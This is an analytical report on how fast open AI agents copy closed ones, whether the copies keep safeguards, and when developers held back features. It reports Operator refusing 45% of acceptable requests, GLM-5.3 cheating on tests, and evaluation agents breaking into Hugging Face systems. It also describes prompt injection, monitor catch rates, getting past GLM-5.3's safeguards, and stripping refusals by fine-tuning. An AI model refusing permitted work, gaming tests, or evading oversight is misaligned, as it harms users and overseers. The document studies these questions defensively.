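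OpenAI followed in November. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) reports that OpenAI's testers could extract protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts and from GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2%. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API now discards the reasoning that came after it. O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

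These defences make distillation less efficient but don't prevent it. In Anthropic's test, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. A model trained on summaries scored 8.6 points lower, at 71.8%, but was still capable at coding. 许's account gives no score for the model before this training, so the result doesn't show how much it learned from Claude overall.

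An agent's actions are harder to hide than its reasoning. The customer's scaffold has to receive each search, click or command to carry it out, so the customer can record them all. A distiller can then use another model to supply the missing reasoning, as the OpenCUA team did with recordings of people.

It is too early to see whether Anthropic's defences against distillation have affected the lag. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month that Anthropic described them, and must have done much of the training earlier. If distillation matters as much as the US agencies believe, open models released in 2027 should take longer to catch up, unless their developers get round the defences or find a better source of data.

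### What the averages hide

An average over many benchmarks can hide long lags in particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, where developers cannot practise on the questions. A company's unreleased feature is more like a private benchmark than a public one, so the published averages may understate how long open models would take to match it.

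A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. This worked for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Reliability can stretch the lag as well. METR's usual horizon requires only a 50% chance of success, which is too low for an agent that makes payments. With the formula for METR's curve, the longest task a model completes with probability p is:

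t = h × e^(−ln(p/(1−p))/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, as before. Mozilla's closed model has a horizon of 12 hours and an open one has a horizon of 6.9 hours. If β were 1 for the closed model and 0.8 for the open one, values chosen only for illustration, the closed model could handle 3-hour tasks at 80% reliability and the open one 1.2-hour tasks. The ratio would grow from 1.74 to about 2.5, and at a doubling time of 5.5 months the lag would grow from 4.4 months to about seven. If the two curves were equally steep, the lag would stay at 4.4 months.

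The lag also depends on hardware, since few users have a cluster large enough to run Kimi K3. Mozilla estimates that the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that open models that run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. Individuals who run an agent on their own machines therefore face a longer lag than companies with their own servers.

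Renting avoids most of that expense, and open models are usually cheaper to rent than closed ones. Hugging Face put the cost at about a tenth of that of closed models in some uses. GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5 had almost equal success rates on DeepSWE, but GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and Claude Fable 5 cost $13.41. But users who rent depend on a hosting company, which can close their accounts or monitor what their agents do, just as the seller of a closed model can.

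## Do the copies keep the safeguards?

Benchmarks such as GAIA and OSWorld score agents on completing tasks, so a copy can match the original's score without any of its safeguards. OpenAI's Operator is a good test case because OpenAI explained in detail how it tried to make the agent safe, and developers have since released several open agents that do similar work. Whether a copy keeps a given safeguard depends mainly on which layer of the system implements it.

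### Operator's safeguards

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) covers three sources of harm: users who ask for something harmful, mistakes by the model, and websites meant to mislead the model.

To measure how often the agent made mistakes, OpenAI gave it 100 everyday jobs, such as buying things and managing email, before adding any safeguards. It made 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask the user for confirmation before it bought, sent or deleted anything, which cut the risk by about 90%. At those rates, someone who gave the agent 20 jobs a day would face a serious mistake about once a day without confirmations and about once every ten days with them.

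Operator refused some tasks that were legal, such as trading shares. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" paused it when the user became inactive or left the page. When a site needed a password, Operator stopped and let the user type it in. Futurism reported that this was called "takeover mode".

| Safeguard | Layer | OpenAI's test result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods | Model | Refused 97% |
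| Refusing high-stakes tasks, such as bank transactions | Model and scaffold | Refused 94% |
| Asking before consequential actions | Model and scaffold | Asked 92% of the times it should have, over 607 tasks |
| Handing control to the user for passwords | Scaffold | Not given |
| Watch mode on sensitive sites | Scaffold | Not given |
| Ignoring orders in web pages and emails | Model | Obeyed 23%, against 62% without protection |
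| A monitor that looks for such orders | Service | Caught 76 of 77 |
| Blocked websites, rate limits and checks for abuse | Service | Not given |

OpenAI built two safeguards into both the model's training and its written instructions. When it moved Operator to its o3 model, OpenAI used extra training data to teach the model when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. The scaffold also sent a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with every request. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes the part that told the model to ask before the last step of any task with "external side effects". Another passage, in *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, told it to have users enter credentials through takeover mode. A copy that runs on the same model keeps the trained behavior but lacks such instructions unless its developer writes new ones.

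OpenAI faced this problem itself on 11 March 2025, when it began offering the model to selected developers through its API. Those developers could change the standing instructions and run the agent on an ordinary computer instead of in OpenAI's browser. OpenAI acknowledged that this made it easier to get the model to do forbidden things, and that it could lead to spam and fraud on a larger scale. It passed its warnings about suspicious pages on to developers, offered them a ready-made isolated environment and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI ran the monitoring itself, but the warnings and the isolated environment helped only if developers used them.

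Browserbase's Open Operator had to use one of OpenAI's general models, so it inherited whatever refusals OpenAI had trained into that model but none of Operator's special training.

Safeguards can also annoy honest users, which gives them a reason to prefer a copy. In OpenAI's standard test, Operator refused 45% of acceptable requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had made Operator especially cautious for its first release.

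### What three open agents include

OpenManus and Browser Use have already appeared as alternatives to Manus and Operator. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can run commands, read and write files, and send messages.

The table compares their documentation with Operator's safeguards. The Browser Use column draws on *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), in which Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded public information about 30 widely used agents.

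| Safeguard | OpenManus at launch | Browser Use | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before consequential actions | None described | Absent | Optional for commands; off by default |
| Leaving passwords to the user | None described | None found | Advice to keep secrets out of the agent's reach |
| Supervision on sensitive sites | None described | None found, but the user can pause or stop the agent | None described |
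| Protection against orders in outside text | None described | None found | Marks outside text as untrusted |
| Isolated environment | None described | Recommended | Optional; off by default |

In all three cases, refusals depend on which model the user selects. When people run the agent themselves, only the company supplying the model can watch for abuse, and if they run the model from downloaded weights, no company can. Users can also train a downloaded model further to remove its refusals.

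The launch instructions for OpenManus, which Liang and colleagues built in three hours, explain how to install the program and connect it to a model.

Browser Use is a more mature product. The Index lists its user approval as "None", which means the researchers confirmed that it was absent, rather than "None found", which means they could not find any public information. *Browser Use Desktop Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, reports the same gap in a desktop version. It also explains that this version can import the user's cookies from Chrome, which gives the agent access to every site where the user is logged in. An agent with those cookies may never need to ask for a password, so a takeover mode would protect much less than it did in Operator.

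OpenClaw has more safeguards than the other two, but the main ones are off by default. It runs commands on the user's computer without asking. OpenClaw's security guide calls this an intentional choice for a personal assistant with one trusted user, and says that users who need stricter rules can turn them on. Other defaults are cautious. The agent ignores messages from strangers until its owner approves them, and the program that controls it accepts connections only from the same machine. OpenClaw also includes a command that checks the user's settings for common mistakes.

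These defaults protect OpenClaw quite well against a stranger who tries to give it orders directly, but much less well when its owner asks it to read something a stranger wrote.

### Orders hidden in the reading matter

In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions in text it reads while working, such as a web page, email or file. The model receives its user's request and that text as parts of one long input, and it can mistake the text for the request.

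OpenAI gives an example that Operator handled properly. The user asked it to check their email, and one message, with the subject "Instructions for OpenAI Operator: Open this email immediately", told Operator to fill in a survey. Operator described the message to the user and asked whether to go ahead. An agent without that habit might have opened the link.

Supervision matters so much here because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. A rough formula for the chance that an attack succeeds is:

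P = s × m × u

s is the share of such orders that the model obeys, m is the share that a separate monitor misses, and u is the share that no person stops. OpenAI's final model obeyed 23% of the orders in one test, and the monitor missed one attempt out of 77 in another. Together they would let through about 0.3%, before the user had a chance to intervene. A copy that ran the same model with no monitor and nobody watching would have m = u = 1, and P would be 23%. With a model that had no protection of its own, P would be 62%.

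These figures only illustrate how the layers combine, because the two numbers come from different tests and an order that fools the model may also be more likely than average to get past the monitor. OpenAI built the first test from 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, so ordinary pages would give much lower figures. Its staff reviewed the remaining failures and considered only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

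A service can also update its safeguards faster. During one round of testing, OpenAI raised the share of attacks its monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. An improvement like that would have reached every Operator user at once, whereas users of a self-hosted agent have to install each update themselves.

The monitor rarely got in the way. It flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

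OpenClaw's developers write that "prompt injection is not solved". They treat instructions to the model as soft guidance, and advise users to assume the model can be manipulated and therefore to limit what the agent can reach. They also warn that smaller and cheaper models are generally easier to hijack, and advise against giving them tools or untrusted messages. Few people who want to run everything at home have the hardware for the largest open models, so the copies that depend least on any company may be among the easiest to hijack.

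The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in August 2026. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the NCSC recommended isolated environments and active human oversight, and urged organisations to keep the ability to shut agents down. The agency said the risks grow as agents become more autonomous.

### Are closed agents any safer?

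The Index doesn't support generalizing from Operator to the claim that closed agents have safeguards and open ones don't. It has 45 fields for each of its 30 agents, including eight on safety, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Only seven of the agents had an open-source scaffold, so most of the empty fields must belong to closed products.

Some of the comparisons are surprising:

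| Agent | Scaffold | Safety fields with information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Closed | 8 of 8 |
| Browser Use | Open source | 2 of 8 |
| Manus | Closed | 1 of 8 |

Browser Use's two fields are its advice about isolation and its procedure for reporting security flaws. This is a poor record, but slightly better than Manus's. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an open-source scaffold and was one of only three agents in the Index with documented outside testing. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is closed, and the researchers found neither safety evaluations nor an isolated environment for it. Comet carries on without approval once it has started, whereas ChatGPT agent asks before a checkout.

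Safety reporting seems to depend more on the type of product and the size of the company than on whether the code is open. Information was missing for 66% of the safety fields for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The largest AI companies, which have safety teams and train their own models, reported the most.

One sign of a difference in the other direction is that two of the seven agents with open scaffolds had no documented way to stop them, compared with two of the other 23. Those numbers are too small to prove much.

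The Index also has limits for this purpose. Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies disclosed but did not test how the agents behaved. They included only agents that people could use without programming skills, which excluded many quick copies. They closed the Index on 31 December 2025, before OpenClaw drew much attention.

hCaptcha, a company that sells websites protection against bots, did test behaviour. In October 2025 its researchers gave well-known browser agents 20 common kinds of abuse to carry out, including testing stolen payment cards and impersonating customers to support staff. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports that the products attempted nearly every request. hCaptcha has a commercial reason to stress this danger, but the result is a useful check on OpenAI's 97%, which came from OpenAI's own set of tasks. A copy that loses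 a product's safeguards loses less if those safeguards rarely worked.

### OpenClaw's security record

OpenClaw has a long list of published flaws. GitLab's security advisory database includes one that could let an add-on write files outside its own folder, one that could send chat messages to the wrong account, and one in the check that determines which commands may run freely.

A more serious advisory concerned a tool that lets OpenClaw's agent change its own configuration. A guard was supposed to keep the agent away from sensitive settings, but according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, it relied on a hand-maintained list that had fallen behind as the program grew. A hijacked agent could therefore make lasting changes to how the program ran commands and where it sent credentials. OpenClaw has since reversed the rule, so the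 agent can change only a few named settings, and any new setting is off limits unless a developer decides otherwise.

Unlike Operator, OpenClaw lets users install "skills", small add-on packages that let it do new tasks. Staufer and colleagues cite a February 2026 article in The Decoder about malicious skills that delivered malware to people who installed them. OpenClaw's guide now tells users to treat skill folders as trusted code and to restrict who can change them.

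A long list of advisories doesn't prove that OpenClaw is less secure than closed agents. Anyone can read its code and report a flaw, and its developers publish the fixes, whereas a company can fix flaws on its own servers without telling anyone. The Index found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of its 30 agents, and all eight were closed products, including Claude Code, ChatGPT and Manus. Popular products attract more researchers, so that count doesn't prove weaker security either.

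The combination of OpenClaw's defaults makes it riskier. The same flaw does more damage in an agent that can run any command on its owner's computer than in one that has only a browser on a company's virtual machine.

### Attackers don't need new tools

The failures described so far mostly harm an agent's own user, but some people want an agent without safeguards so they can use it against others.

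On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the agency, the attackers combined "agentic offensive frameworks" with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are scaffolds that developers originally wrote for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The most prominent was Artex, which was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

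Attackers can use both closed and open models. Resellers give them access to closed models, much as resellers allegedly did for the developers who distilled Claude. The company that provides a closed model can still shut down those accounts, but nobody can cut off an open model that attackers run themselves.

The open models are good enough for much of this work. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation that compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with two closed models released six to nine weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new weaknesses.

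That weakness may not limit attackers much. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, but also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

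So the safeguards on the best closed agents did not prevent this rise, and the attackers did not need the newest abilities. This is relevant to how much one company's restraint can achieve, but it is little evidence about attacks that would require a better model than anyone can download.

### What defenders gain from open agents

Openness has safety benefits. Users can read an open scaffold to check whether it asks for approval before making a purchase, and add that step if it doesn't. With a closed agent, they rely on what the company discloses. For many of the business agents in the Index, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone could monitor an individual run.

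Developers can also build safer versions of a popular agent without waiting for its creators. Later open agents, such as NemoClaw and ZeroClaw, come with sandboxes and approval steps. Many of the safeguards are in the layers that outsiders copy fastest, so a developer can add confirmations or an isolated environment in much less time than it takes to train a model.

An open agent can keep data on its owner's machine if the model runs there too. OpenClaw, for example, stores records of past sessions locally, where any program with access to the files can read them. The owner, rather than a company, then has to protect those records.

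Hugging Face turned to an open model in July 2026, after an AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading closed models, accessed through APIs. This meant sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reported that staff had tried an unnamed model from one of the leading American companies.

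The team switched to Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, and ran it on its own servers. The team reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and didn't have to send logs containing stolen credentials to another provider.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a commercial interest in publicising this story, but its conclusion was moderate. It advised defenders to test a capable model on their own infrastructure before they need it, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed providers could also solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams fewer restrictions.

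At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack. METR's investigation the following month found that the attackers were about 700 OpenAI agents from a cybersecurity evaluation. A model that anyone could download therefore helped to investigate an attack by a closed developer's agents.

Defenders still seem to be behind overall. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker can let an agent try thousands of things and ignore the failures, but a defender who does the same on a working network may cause an outage.

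## What happened to features that developers held back?

AI companies have withheld systems on safety grounds since at least 2019, usually for a few months at a time. Other developers have often released something comparable in the meantime. It is harder to tell whether those releases ever persuaded a company to stop waiting, because companies tend to cite their safeguards when they open access, even if a competitor's launch also played a part.

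### GPT-2 and its first full-size copy

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a passage from its opening lines. GPT-2 is the best-known early case of a developer withholding a language model over possible misuse, although it was not an agent. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. The company published a version with less than a tenth of the parameters and held back the full model, training data and training code.

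OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The company hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It then published larger versions in stages, with 345 million parameters in May and 774 million on 20 August. In August it noted that nobody else had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size.

Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own version of OpenAI's GPT-2, called OpenGPT-2. OpenAI had said it trained GPT-2 on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, so Gokaslan and Cohen could assemble a similar collection. They adapted the code of Grover, an academic model for writing and detecting fake news, and used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. They reported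 results close to GPT-2's on most of the standard tests they ran. They argued that many other people could do the same work, and that researchers needed such a model to learn to detect machine-written text.

Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had also trained a model of the same size and would release it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

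OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, 264 days after announcing it and 75 days after OpenGPT-2 appeared. By then the software company Salesforce had also published a slightly larger model, CTRL.

In May, OpenAI listed the likelihood and timing of copies by others among the factors in its decision to release the next size. In November, it wrote that it had kept to its original schedule, even though others had released larger models, to provide an example of a complete staged release. It also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By OpenAI's account, OpenGPT-2 did not bring the final release forward, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have waited longer if no copy had existed.

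### OpenAI's computer-use agent

The evidence that OpenAI delayed its computer-use agent, Operator, is weaker because it comes from the press. In early January 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that worries about prompt injection were one reason OpenAI had not yet launched it. Anthropic had been offering computer use to developers since 22 October 2024. Google had shown its browser agent, Project Mariner, in December 2024 but had given only selected testers access.

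OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025, 93 days after Anthropic's beta. Those 93 days don't measure how long OpenAI delayed Operator, which is unknown because the company had never announced an earlier date. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI planned to release Operator in January, and the company did so. Any postponement over prompt injection may therefore have happened before November or lasted only days.

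Anthropic knew about the same danger but chose to release computer use. It warned developers about prompt injection and advised them to run the agent on a separate virtual machine, away from sensitive data. In its account of developing the feature, Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce computer use while models were still fairly weak, so that everyone could find the safety problems before the stakes rose.

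The two companies also had different customers in mind. Anthropic sold computer use to programmers who had to set up a machine for it, while OpenAI was about to offer Operator to subscribers who would use it to shop and read their email. A company could reasonably accept more risk when selling to programmers.

OpenAI built safeguards against prompt injection into Operator, which is consistent with the press report. The safeguards reduced the problem but did not solve it. No public document shows whether Anthropic's beta affected that decision.

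### OpenClaw and always-on agents

An open-source project released an always-on personal agent before the companies did. An always-on agent such as OpenClaw keeps running when its user is away. It remembers earlier requests, checks for new messages and can start work on a schedule.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, started OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project that connected WhatsApp to an AI model. It became popular in late January 2026 under the name Clawdbot, which Steinberger changed after Anthropic objected that it was too close to "Claude". By the end of the month, Steinberger reported that the project had more than 100,000 GitHub stars and had drawn two million visitors in one week.

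The large companies already had most of the parts. They sold models that could use tools, and some sold agents that could browse or write code. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked in February why OpenClaw had succeeded where so many companies working on agents had not, Steinberger answered that they took themselves too seriously, and that it was hard to compete with someone doing it for fun. He did not say that safety had held them back.

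Other people saw a safety reason. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argued at the end of January that demand for such an assistant was now obvious, and that the big question was whether anyone could build a safe version. OpenClaw could read a user's private messages, take in text from strangers and run commands, a combination that a large company would have trouble defending if something went wrong. Caution could plausibly explain why the companies had not released such a product. But none of them had announced that it was withholding one, and lack of interest or slow development would fit the facts equally well.

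The companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI hired Steinberger in mid-February to work on personal agents, and he said OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open source. He wrote that he wanted to build an agent that even his mother could use, and that this would require access to the newest models and more thought about safety. Perplexity launched an agent called Computer in late February and in March announced a version that would run continuously on a user's Mac mini. In March, Anthropic let users send tasks from a phone to Claude on their desktop, and let programmers message its coding agent through Telegram and Discord.

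OpenClaw's popularity very probably influenced these launches. They came soon after it and offered some of the same features, and OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator. But a company can respond to proven demand without having held anything back, so this case is poor evidence about restraint. It does show that a single developer can release a type of agent before any large company does. If the large companies were being cautious, their caution did not keep the product off the market.

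### Mythos and its limited release

Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos models is the clearest recent case, because the company publicly gave a reason and later dates. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them before then.

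Anthropic announced the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to attack it. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. Its partners in a programme called Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

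OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. So despite its restriction, Anthropic was not the only company with such a model for long, but OpenAI also put limits on its models.

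Some restrictions remained after the general release in June. The public got Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against use for hacking, so Anthropic was now withholding one use of the model instead of the whole model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploits.

The US government also restricted Mythos and Fable for a time. It lifted export controls on both after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to a video caption accompanying Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026). The limits on access are therefore harder to interpret, because Anthropic did not choose all of them.

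Amodei said that by waiting, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was replying to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic lost. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious from outside.

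### When open models caught up with Mythos

The date on which open-weights models matched Mythos depends on who did the testing. Four sets of results bear on it.

Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, the same month as Anthropic's general release. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February that was weaker than Mythos. UK AISI judged that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks, which put it four to seven months behind. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. It warned that the new figure could not be used to predict when an open model would make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

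Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, were more impressed, finding GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models. But they tested it on investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, and a model can find a flaw without being able to turn it into a working attack.

The two government bodies then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to attack 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. They turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The best American model took complete control of the target for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none. On the simulated network,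 Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, came much closer. In Anthropic's tests, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference of 1.5 percentage points is small enough to be chance.

| Open-weights model | Test | Open model | Closed models |
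|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Simulated network, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Simulated network, average steps out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | ExploitBench, complete control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Anthropic's test, exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |

The first three rows show the average for the best American models, which the two institutes did not name in their summary. The last row is the only direct comparison with Mythos Preview, and it comes from Anthropic, which made Mythos and has an interest in the result. Nearly equal performance supports Anthropic's warnings about unprotected open models, but also makes its own product look less special.

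Independent testers were less definite. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weights model at hacking, but that ranking doesn't show how it compares with Mythos. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months, which, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model could carry out multi-stage attacks but broke instructions during testing. Cheating can inflate a model's score, so testers have to check how it reached each answer.

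If Anthropic's comparison is right, an open model, GLM-5.3, reached Mythos Preview's level at building exploits four to five months after the April announcement. The public could download it from late August, two to three months after Anthropic's general release, so it came too late to have influenced that release. GPT-5.5 came early enough, but neither Amodei nor Anthropic's researchers gave it as a reason for the release.

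Z.ai also held its model back, but for much less time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at attacking software. Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. It also let vetted security partners evaluate the model before it published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them. Fasano and colleagues later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards.

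The predicted harm was slow to appear in public. On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month. According to Blanco, Lambert took this as an argument against banning open models. But investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, so a lack of public cases is weak evidence. In November, the NCSC reported that attacks using open models and resold access to closed ones had risen.

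### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay announcing several new delays at once. Press coverage often ran them together. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, but the six weeks apply to training. Amodei's own words, which CyberScoop also quotes, separate the measures:

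- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Amodei said they were not yet good enough for more capable models. He gave no end date.
- It delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal.

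Amodei also promised to try waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model to research more capable ones, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

The release pause is the most similar of these to the earlier cases, because the models are finished but customers can't have them. With the training delay, outsiders have nothing to copy because the model doesn't exist yet. The delay's effect will depend on whether competitors keep training in the meantime.

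Amodei said that no security incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the training delay. In the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he called six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He mentioned competitors there to show how much the delay set Anthropic back, not as a reason for it.

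In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wanted to slow down instead, with laws that would make other companies do the same.

Readers proposed their own explanations. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that such a deception would be serious enough for an employee to expose it. A third, RogerDearnaley, suspected that Anthropic felt safer slowing down because its new defences against distillation were making Chinese companies fall behind. That is reasonable, but Amodei did not give this reason, and it is too early to see such an effect.

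Other evidence suggests that the change was real. Amodei said Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that shares in Anthropic, which had gone public earlier that month, rose by about 7% after the announcement, though one day's trading can't show what the pause will cost in sales. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough.

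### The cases side by side

The lengths of these delays aren't directly comparable. OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld it on the same day, so that delay has a clear start. The Mythos delay is counted from the month when Anthropic says it first had the models. OpenAI never announced when Operator was ready, and no company is known to have decided against an always-on agent. The November pauses became public only days ago, so it is too early to see how competitors will respond.

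| Case | What the developer held back | Stated reason | How long | What others released meanwhile | Evidence that this changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full model, training data and code | Fake news, impersonation, spam | 264 days for the full model | OpenGPT-2 after 189 days; CTRL | OpenAI weighed likely copies in May, but said in November that it had kept to its plan |
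| Operator, 2024–25 | Computer-use agent | Prompt injection, according to The Information | Unknown; launched 93 days after Anthropic's beta | Anthropic's computer use | None public |
| Always-on agents, 2026 | No announced product | None given; observers suspected safety concerns | Unknown | OpenClaw | The companies' launches soon afterwards suggest influence, but not that they had been holding back |
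| Mythos, 2026 | General access | Time for defenders to fix flaws | About 4 months; exploit work still requires registration | GPT-5.5; GLM-5.3 only after general release | None public; Anthropic credited better safeguards |
| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough | No end date | Too early to tell | None public |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Alignment and security of the weights | At least 6 weeks | Too early to tell | None public; Amodei mentioned competitors only as a measure of the cost |

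## If others will copy it, does holding back achieve anything?

Many people in the AI industry believe a company that holds back alone mainly hurts itself. If others will soon offer the same feature, the public gets it anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the cautious company loses customers. Anthropic included a version of this argument in its official policy in February 2026, nine months before it delayed its own training run. Fast copies such as OpenManus support the argument less than they seem to, because a copy follows a launch and is poor evidence of what would have happened without one.

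### The case against holding back alone

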